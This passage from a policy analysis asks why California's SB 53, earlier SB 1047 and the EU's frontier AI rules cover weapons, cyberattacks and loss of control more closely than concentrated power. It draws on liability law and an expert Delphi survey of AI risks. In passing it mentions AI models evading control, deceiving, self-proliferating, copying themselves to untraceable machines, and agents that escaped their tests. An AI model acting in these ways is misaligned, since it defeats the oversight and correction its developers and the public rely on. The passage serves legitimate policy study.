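Laws impose duties on people and organisations. A prosecutor can charge someone who uses a model to hack a hospital but cannot charge the model, and most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. Legislators might find misuse easier to cover because it involves a person who can be charged.

California's bills show how difficult it is to describe a machine's conduct in law without comparing it to a human's. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 covered a model that acted by itself in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it with the required state of mind. SB 53 makes a similar comparison for crimes such as murder and theft, but lists evasion of control separately, probably because there is no matching human offence.

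However, much of the law applies even when nobody intended harm. Negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care. Under strict product liability, a ladder maker may owe compensation for a defective ladder even if everyone at the factory was careful. Rules on aviation accidents require reports and investigations whether or not anyone is to blame. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly treats software as a product, and claimants don't have to prove fault.

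Misalignment fits accident law fairly well, since a misaligned model is a product that behaves in ways its maker didn't intend. Misuse is harder to fit, because the maker can blame the criminal. In its July letter, Anthropic says that if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, courts would rightly not blame the manufacturer, who had no realistic way to prevent it. But it argues that AI developers can train a model to refuse, so they have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. Accident law therefore has to stretch further to cover misuse than to cover a malfunction, which is the opposite of what the blame explanation predicts.

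California also had a suitable legal form available and dropped it. Calvin describes "reasonable care" as the most common standard in existing liability law. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* points out that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, does not make developers liable for the harms their models cause. Anthropic had proposed combining light enforcement before a disaster with liability after one. SB 53 includes only the light enforcement, though ordinary liability law presumably still applies.

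A defender of the blame explanation could answer that legislators couldn't rely on liability because it is poorly suited to catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $50 billion releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $50 million, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it at most a twentieth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage. Victims would also have to prove that the model was defective and caused their losses, which would be hard if the model had copied itself to machines that nobody could find.

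That is a good argument for rules that apply before any harm, but it applies to weapons and cyberattacks as much as to misalignment, so it doesn't explain why a law would cover misuse better. If the blame explanation were right, laws would cover hackers who use models before they covered models that hack by themselves, but SB 53 does the reverse. Laws would also cover concentrated power well, since it always has human culprits, but their coverage of it is poor.

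### What experts and politicians feared

Legislators may have covered the dangers that specialists told them were worst. The best evidence on specialists' views is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts considered 24 risks over the next five years, dividing 100 points among five levels of severity. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

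The experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies carry on as now and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions. The first five risks in the table had the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, carrying on as now | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
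| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% | at most 10% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

Misalignment didn't make the top five, even though the experts thought it more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe. This is because the ranking uses average severity, and the experts gave false information more probability at the middle severity levels. The exact order means little, since the first four averages differ by at most 0.02 on a five-point scale and the uncertainty ranges for the chance of catastrophe overlap.

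The percentages are probably too high. Some of the experts nominated themselves, and each rated the severity only of risks in their own field, which may especially worry them. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled forecasters do. These biases matter less for comparing the risks than for judging how large each one is.

The laws partly match the experts' priorities. Weapons and cyberattacks are near the top of both lists. "Dangerous capabilities" includes deception and self-proliferation, which overlap with loss of control. The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and California and the EU divide the work similarly.

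Centralisation of power is the clear case where legislators have not followed the experts. When the experts each chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Some of them may have been thinking of inequality, because the study's definition covers unequal distribution of AI's benefits as well as seizure of political power. Even so, Schwab and colleagues found centralisation of power in only five risk-assessment provisions, compared with 21 for cyber.

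The study can't have influenced the main laws, because the EU published its Code two months before the first round and California's governor signed SB 53 in the month that round began. A defender of this explanation could also argue that legislators listen to the few experts who advise them directly rather than to the average opinion of 272. Bengio's role in Europe supports that view.

Politicians also react to events. Anthropic's Mythos model influenced both the White House and the House bill's Democratic sponsor in 2026, and the turn to security language made hacking and weapons easier to discuss. These changes help explain why the June order focuses narrowly on cyber ability, but they don't explain the clauses on loss of control, which California adopted before Mythos and before agents escaped from their tests.

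Some critics object to these priorities because focusing on catastrophes neglects people whom AI already harms. Gupta and Reddie make a version of this argument about American security policy. They write that institutions in richer countries define safety in terms of the most capable models and existential risk. Meanwhile, people in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America face imported surveillance systems, biased policing and exclusion by biometric checks. Much of this technology isn't based on language models, so a compute threshold wouldn't cover it.

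The people who set these priorities may be unrepresentative. CSIS describes voices from the Global South as "conspicuously absent" from the drafting of frontier rules, and 79% of the experts in the Delphi study came from Europe or North America.

The criticism applies to frontier laws and export controls but not to AI law in general, which has more provisions on fundamental rights than on loss of control. One kind of rule also probably doesn't displace the other. Repealing California's SB 53, for example, would not help people whom a surveillance camera had misidentified. The critics have a stronger argument about exports, because Europe's bans on biometric surveillance protect people in Europe but do little for people in countries that buy the same tools.

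### What each explanation predicts

In this table, "strong" means the explanation predicts explicit duties on developers, and "weak" means it predicts few or none. The last row gives the result for the regimes that regulate frontier developers.

| Explanation | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Theft of weights | Power | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak | Partial: wrong on loss of control, better on thresholds than on lists |
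| Industry influence | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak | Good on how strict American duties are, poor on which risks they name |
| Blame | Strong | Strong for assisted attacks, weak for autonomous ones | Weak | Strong | Strong | Poor: wrong on autonomous attacks, loss of control and power |
| Expert priorities | Strong | Strong | Strong | No clear prediction | Strong | Good except on power |
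| Actual coverage | Strong | Strong for autonomous attacks, mixed for assisted ones | Strong for the outcome, weak for misalignment as a cause | Strong on security, mixed on reporting | Weak | |
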